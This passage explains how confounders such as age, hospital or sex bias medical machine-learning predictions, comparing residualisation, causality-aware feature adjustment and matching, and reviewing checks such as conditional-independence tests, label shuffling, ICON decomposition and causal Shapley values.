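Adversarial training avoids this bias by preventing the network from using information about age while it learns. But the network's only input is the image, so it can't subtract what is typical for a person's age unless that age can be estimated from the image. If shrinkage were the only feature, the only linear prediction uncorrelated with age would be a constant. A real scan has many features, and the network can still use those unrelated to age.

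Both approaches work when the covariate is plainly visible in the image, like a dermatologist's mark beside a mole. The analyst may also want decorrelation, for instance when the covariate is a sensitive variable that should not influence predictions even through the features. For this case, Pfeuffer and colleagues offer an optional extra step, which residualises f(X) after it has been estimated with the control variable included. In the brain example, this gives 0.5(X − 0.6Z), with the correct slope.

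In an anticausal task, overall decorrelation also conflicts with Veitch and colleagues' condition, which requires independence only among cases with the same label. An adversary that predicts age separately within each level of severity would enforce that condition.

### Choosing by the direction of the arrow

Chaibub Neto models the features given the label, and Pfeuffer and colleagues model the label given the features. Both regressions can be fitted to the same data, but usually only one describes a causal mechanism.

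In the Parkinson's example, the mechanism is the equation for walking. The regression for severity is unstable, with an age coefficient of 0.18 in training and −0.75 in deployment. Treating 0.566X as the contribution of walking and averaging over age does not remove the effect of age on walking from the prediction.

| Method | Prediction | Error in training | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
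| No adjustment | 0.70X | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Control variable or back-door classifier, averaged over age | 0.57X | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Residualisation | 0.57(X − 0.74Z) | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Causality-aware features | 0.78(X − 0.5Z) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the brain example, shrinkage promotes the disease, so regressing shrinkage on severity and age conditions on an effect of both shrinkage and age. The regression gives age a coefficient of 0.30, but its true effect on shrinkage is 0.60, so subtracting 0.30Z would remove only half of that effect. The control variable, however, gives the correct contribution of 0.5X.

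Averaging over the confounder helped with tweets and clinical notes, even though their labels probably influence the text. It probably helped because these data have many features, and the regression can rely on those that depend on the label but hardly at all on the confounder. An analyst with only a few features, each of which depends on both, can't expect the same benefit.

### Pooling data from several sites

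Medical researchers often combine data from several hospitals to get a larger sample. The hospital is then a possible confounder, because both the scanners and the share of patients with the disease differ between hospitals. A common-sense correction is to subtract each hospital's average from its measurements. This is residualisation with the hospital as the confounder, so it has the same flaw.

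Subtracting each hospital's average from its measurements, known as centring, can create a difference between hospitals where none existed. Suppose a disease raises some brain measurement by 10 points, and two hospitals have identical scanners. At hospital A, 60% of the people scanned have the disease, compared with 20% at hospital B, so the averages differ by 4 points only because of the mix of patients. After centring, a person with the disease is 4 points above the average at A but 8 points above it at B.

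The causality-aware version compares people with the same diagnosis. Healthy people at A and B have the same average measurement, so it subtracts nothing. If B's scanner added 3 points to every scan, healthy people there would score 3 points higher, and subtracting 3 points from all of B's scans would remove the scanner's influence but keep the disease's influence.

A confounder can also affect the features differently at each site. Suppose the model from the Parkinson's example, which subtracts 0.5Z, is used at a clinic whose sensors respond more strongly to age, so that the correct coefficient is 0.7. Some of age's influence then remains in the features, and the error varies with the correlation between age and disease at the clinic rather than staying at 0.69. It is 0.58 if the correlation is 0.6 and 0.84 if the correlation is −0.6.

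Repeating the regression on the clinic's own data would solve this, but the clinic may not have many diagnosed patients yet. It can still estimate the new coefficient for age from recordings of healthy volunteers of different ages, because the disease doesn't vary among them. To learn whether the new sensors also respond differently to the disease, it needs recordings from patients whose severity it already knows.

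## Checking whether predictions are still confounded

An adjustment can fail, for example when an analyst matches patients with healthy people too loosely, and test accuracy won't reveal the failure. In 2019, Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed checking for this by adding the model's prediction to the causal diagram and using d-separation to work out which independences should hold in the test data.

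### The prediction as a variable

After training, a model's prediction Ŷ for a new person depends only on that person's features X. In the Parkinson's task, age isn't an input, so the diagram gains one arrow, X → Ŷ. The arrows Z → X and Y → X remain, and so does the association between age (Z) and disease (Y), whether it comes from biology or recruitment.

A successful adjustment removes one of these connections and makes one pair of variables independent:

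| Situation | Missing connection | Independence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | None | None |
| Features reflect only the confounder | Y → X | Ŷ and Y, given Z |
| Successful matching or weighting | Z with Y | Z and Y |
| Successful feature adjustment | Z → X | Ŷ and Z, given Y |

The analyst tests five relationships: each pair among Ŷ, Y and Z without conditioning, Ŷ and Y given Z, and Ŷ and Z given Y. If the diagram is right and faithfulness holds, the variables should be dependent in every case except the one in the table.

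After a feature adjustment, it would be a mistake to expect predictions that are unrelated to age. Older people in the data have the disease more often, so a model that detects nothing but the disease still gives them higher scores. Among people with the same label, that reason disappears. In the worked example, where X = 0.5Z + 0.4Y + noise and the correlation between age and severity is 0.6, the correlations are:

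| Feature behind the prediction | Correlation with age | Same, given severity |
|---|---|---|
| X (no adjustment) | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| X − 0.5Z (causality-aware) | 0.34 | 0 |
| X − 0.74Z (residualised) | 0 | −0.31 |

An analyst who looked only at the first column would choose residualisation over the method that removes exactly the influence of age. The 2019 study lists residualisation among the methods that should make prediction and confounder independent given the label, but Chaibub Neto later showed algebraically that it cannot do so in cases like this one.

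### The mPower reanalysis

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried the check on data from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They used data from 3,944 participants, 796 of them patients, with 50 features that a deep network had extracted from accelerometer recordings. They treated age as the confounder, trained random forests of 500 trees on 30 random splits of the data, and applied each adjustment to both the training and test sets.

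| Adjustment | Test results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five relationships were dependences | Confounded by age |
| Matching | Only age and disease were independent | Worked as intended |
| Approximate inverse weighting | Age and disease seemed independent in a few splits, but a stricter test found an association in all 30 | Some confounding left |
| Residualisation | All five relationships were dependences | Failed |

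The first tests used rank correlations, which detect only relationships that mostly rise or mostly fall. A stricter test using distance correlation, which also detects other curved relationships, confirmed that matching had worked.

The forests scored higher with residualisation than with no adjustment because of an artefact. The four features that had mattered least to the original forests became the four that mattered most, and at least one of these was binary.

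Suppose a regression on age predicts 0.1 + 0.005 × age for such a feature. After the subtraction, a value of 0 becomes −0.30 at age 40 and −0.40 at age 60, and a value of 1 becomes 0.70 and 0.60. The new feature has no overall correlation with age, because the value 1 becomes more common with age. But a forest, which splits the data at thresholds, can now infer a person's age from a feature that used to contain very little information about it.

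### Shuffling labels within groups

An older way to check for confounding is to shuffle the labels among people with the same value of the confounder. If the confounder is sex, men exchange diagnoses only with men, and women only with women. The shuffled labels keep their association with sex but lose any other connection with the features. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) used this to test whether a model had learned anything beyond the confounder. The model has learned something more if it predicts the real labels better than models retrained on shuffled labels predict the shuffled ones.

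In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) used the same shuffling to measure how much a model had learned from the confounder. They divided mPower participants into six groups by gender and three age bands. Without adjustment, the classifiers had an AUROC above 0.81 on the real labels and about 0.70 on the shuffled ones, where 0.50 would mean no confounding. From these figures they estimated an "unconfounded" AUROC of about 0.66. Matching lowered the AUROC on the shuffled labels to about 0.50, while weighting lowered it less. Splitting age into only two bands missed a fair amount of the confounding.

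Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, interpreted the association left after shuffling as due exclusively to the confounder. The 2019 study showed that this is wrong. In the standardised model X = gY + hZ + W from the comparison with residualisation, the covariance of X and Y is g + hr, where r is the correlation between label and confounder, and the confounder's share is hr. Let Y* be the shuffled label. Within each group, Y* is on average unrelated to X, so any association between them must come from their separate associations with Z:

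Cov(X,Y*) = Cov(X,Z) × Cov(Y,Z) = (h + gr) × r = hr + gr²

The extra term gr² arises because part of the features' association with age comes from the disease, and the shuffling method counts that part too. The method gives the right answer only if g = 0, meaning the label has no effect on the features, or if r = 0, meaning there is no confounding to measure.

In the worked example, the total covariance is 0.70, of which age contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the disease contributes 0.40. The shuffling method would attribute 0.74 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 to age and leave 0.26 for the disease. If age had no effect on walking, the method would still attribute 0.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14 to age.

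This derivation is for covariances in a linear model, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues argue that other measures have the same problem. The 2018 estimate of 0.66 was therefore probably too low. The method is still valid for its original purpose of testing whether a model has learned anything beyond the confounder. But researchers still use it to quantify confounding. Sinha and Raamana (2025), for example, do so in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* when choosing which covariates to adjust for.

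### What the checks can miss

Independence given a third variable is hard to test. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, showed in simulations that the conditional version of rank correlation, which the mPower study used, too often detects dependence that isn't there when the relationships are even slightly curved or the distributions slightly non-normal. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no test of conditional independence can avoid excess false alarms for every possible distribution and still have useful power to detect dependence.

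Spisak's own test makes assumptions about the confounder and the label but none about the predictions. It estimates how the confounder depends on the label, then shuffles the confounder's values among people in a way that preserves this dependence. If the predictions are more closely related to the confounder's real values than to nearly all the shuffled ones, the model is confounded. In simulations with 1,000 people, the test almost always detected a confounder that explained 4% of the variance of the predictions. With 50 people, it could fail about half the time to detect one that explained 12%, so finding no confounding in a small matched sample is weak evidence that there is none.

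Spisak applied the test to models that predicted autism from the brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. The test still detected an influence of the centre after a popular correction called COMBAT, but not after residualisation. This is consistent with the algebra above, because the centre explained only about 2% of the variation in diagnosis, so the dependence that residualisation creates would have been too small to detect.

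No test of this kind can find a confounder that nobody recorded. The expected patterns also depend on the diagram. If Z is a mediator, such as a symptom that the disease causes, the predictions of a model that detects only real effects of the disease will still depend on Z given the label. In a causal task such as predicting disease from brain shrinkage, a good prediction should usually depend on age given the label too, because age affects the shrinkage.

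A coarse label can also cause a false alarm. If older patients tend to have more advanced disease than younger patients with the same diagnosis, a model that responds only to the disease will give the older patients higher scores.

The check on matching covers only the matched data. Like other methods that leave the features unchanged, matching can still produce wrong predictions in data where age and disease are related differently.

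### Which concepts a network relies on

The checks so far test one suspected confounder at a time. An analyst with dozens of candidates, such as sex, income and scanner settings, needs a way to narrow them down. The usual approach is to train a simple model, called a linear probe, to predict each candidate from the activity of one layer of the trained network. But a probe can succeed merely because the candidate is correlated with something else in the layer. If the network detects sex, for instance, a probe may also predict income because the two are correlated.

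Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, instead divide the variance of a layer among all the suspects, which they call concepts, and the label:

1. Find the combination of concepts and label that varies most closely with some direction in the layer's activity.
2. Remove what this pair has captured and repeat, until a new pair adds almost nothing.
3. For each pair, divide the explained variance among the concepts and the label, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each receives only what the earlier ones have not already explained.
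4. Add up the shares, and report the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

The test of ICON used simulated images with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the networks. In the last hidden layer, ICON assigned 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts, compared with 39% for the best of seven alternatives. On the networks' final output, one alternative did slightly better than ICON, with 14% compared with ICON's 15%.

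The second test used photographs of melanomas with an artificial microscope border added. When a network had been trained on photographs without the border, ICON assigned the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it was correlated with melanoma in the test photographs. The linear probe assigned it up to 12%. When the training photographs contained the border, the share ICON assigned to it rose with the network's reliance on it, up to 43%.

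Rane and colleagues also audited a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using ICON, they attributed the network's output mainly to sex. They then retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53%. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, but the result is consistent with the ICON analysis.

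For a network that predicted age from brain scans, ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. A conditional-independence test on eight of the concepts found that, given age, the predictions still depended on three of them, the three that ICON had ranked highest.

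ICON's low rate of false alarms comes with a risk of missing real shortcuts. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns everything they share to the one with the larger weight, so a real shortcut can score very low if it is closely correlated with a stronger concept or with the label. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. ICON also assumes linear relationships and can't detect a concept that the analyst didn't supply. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with conditional-independence tests or with data from a different distribution.

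### Importance scores without causal context

Many analysts look for confounding by checking how important each input is to a prediction. A common measure is the Shapley value, which is how much learning a feature's value changes the expected label, averaged over all the sets of other features one might already know. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that Shapley values can mislead even with only two features.

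In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose (G) to test for diabetes (Y), which 15% of patients have, but the patient has eaten breakfast with C grams of carbohydrate:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider. If the glucose reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is over 99% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate and below 0.1% after one with 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley value of breakfast averages its importance without glucose, which is zero, and its importance given glucose, which is negative. The result is negative, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

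Breakfast is a suppressor, so a model should use it to correct the glucose reading. Age is also a suppressor in the version of the Parkinson's example where age and disease are uncorrelated. The best model in that version has an age coefficient of −0.39, which an auditor might mistake for a sign of confounding.

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to set the other features from outside instead of observing them. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, the usual Shapley value uses E(Y|Xⱼ,S) − E(Y|S), and theirs uses

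E(Y|Xⱼ,do(S)) − E(Y|do(S))

Setting glucose removes the arrows into it, so glucose no longer links breakfast to diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. The correction that breakfast makes possible counts towards the importance of glucose instead. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature d-separated from the label when nothing is conditioned on also gets a score of zero.

In a simulation with three features, the ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, while the new ones suggested that it raises the risk. On real measurements of proteins in cells, the new values were closer than the ordinary ones to the association between each protein alone and the target. The theory predicts this, but the correct values for these data are unknown.

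The method requires a known causal diagram without hidden common causes, which auditors often lack. It also becomes slow with many features, since 20 features already give more than half a million possible sets S for each score. Because it estimates the expectations from data rather than from a particular trained model, it describes how features relate to the label, not what the model has learned. In the confounded version of the Parkinson's example, it would give age a high score because age is associated with the disease, whether or not a given model uses that association.
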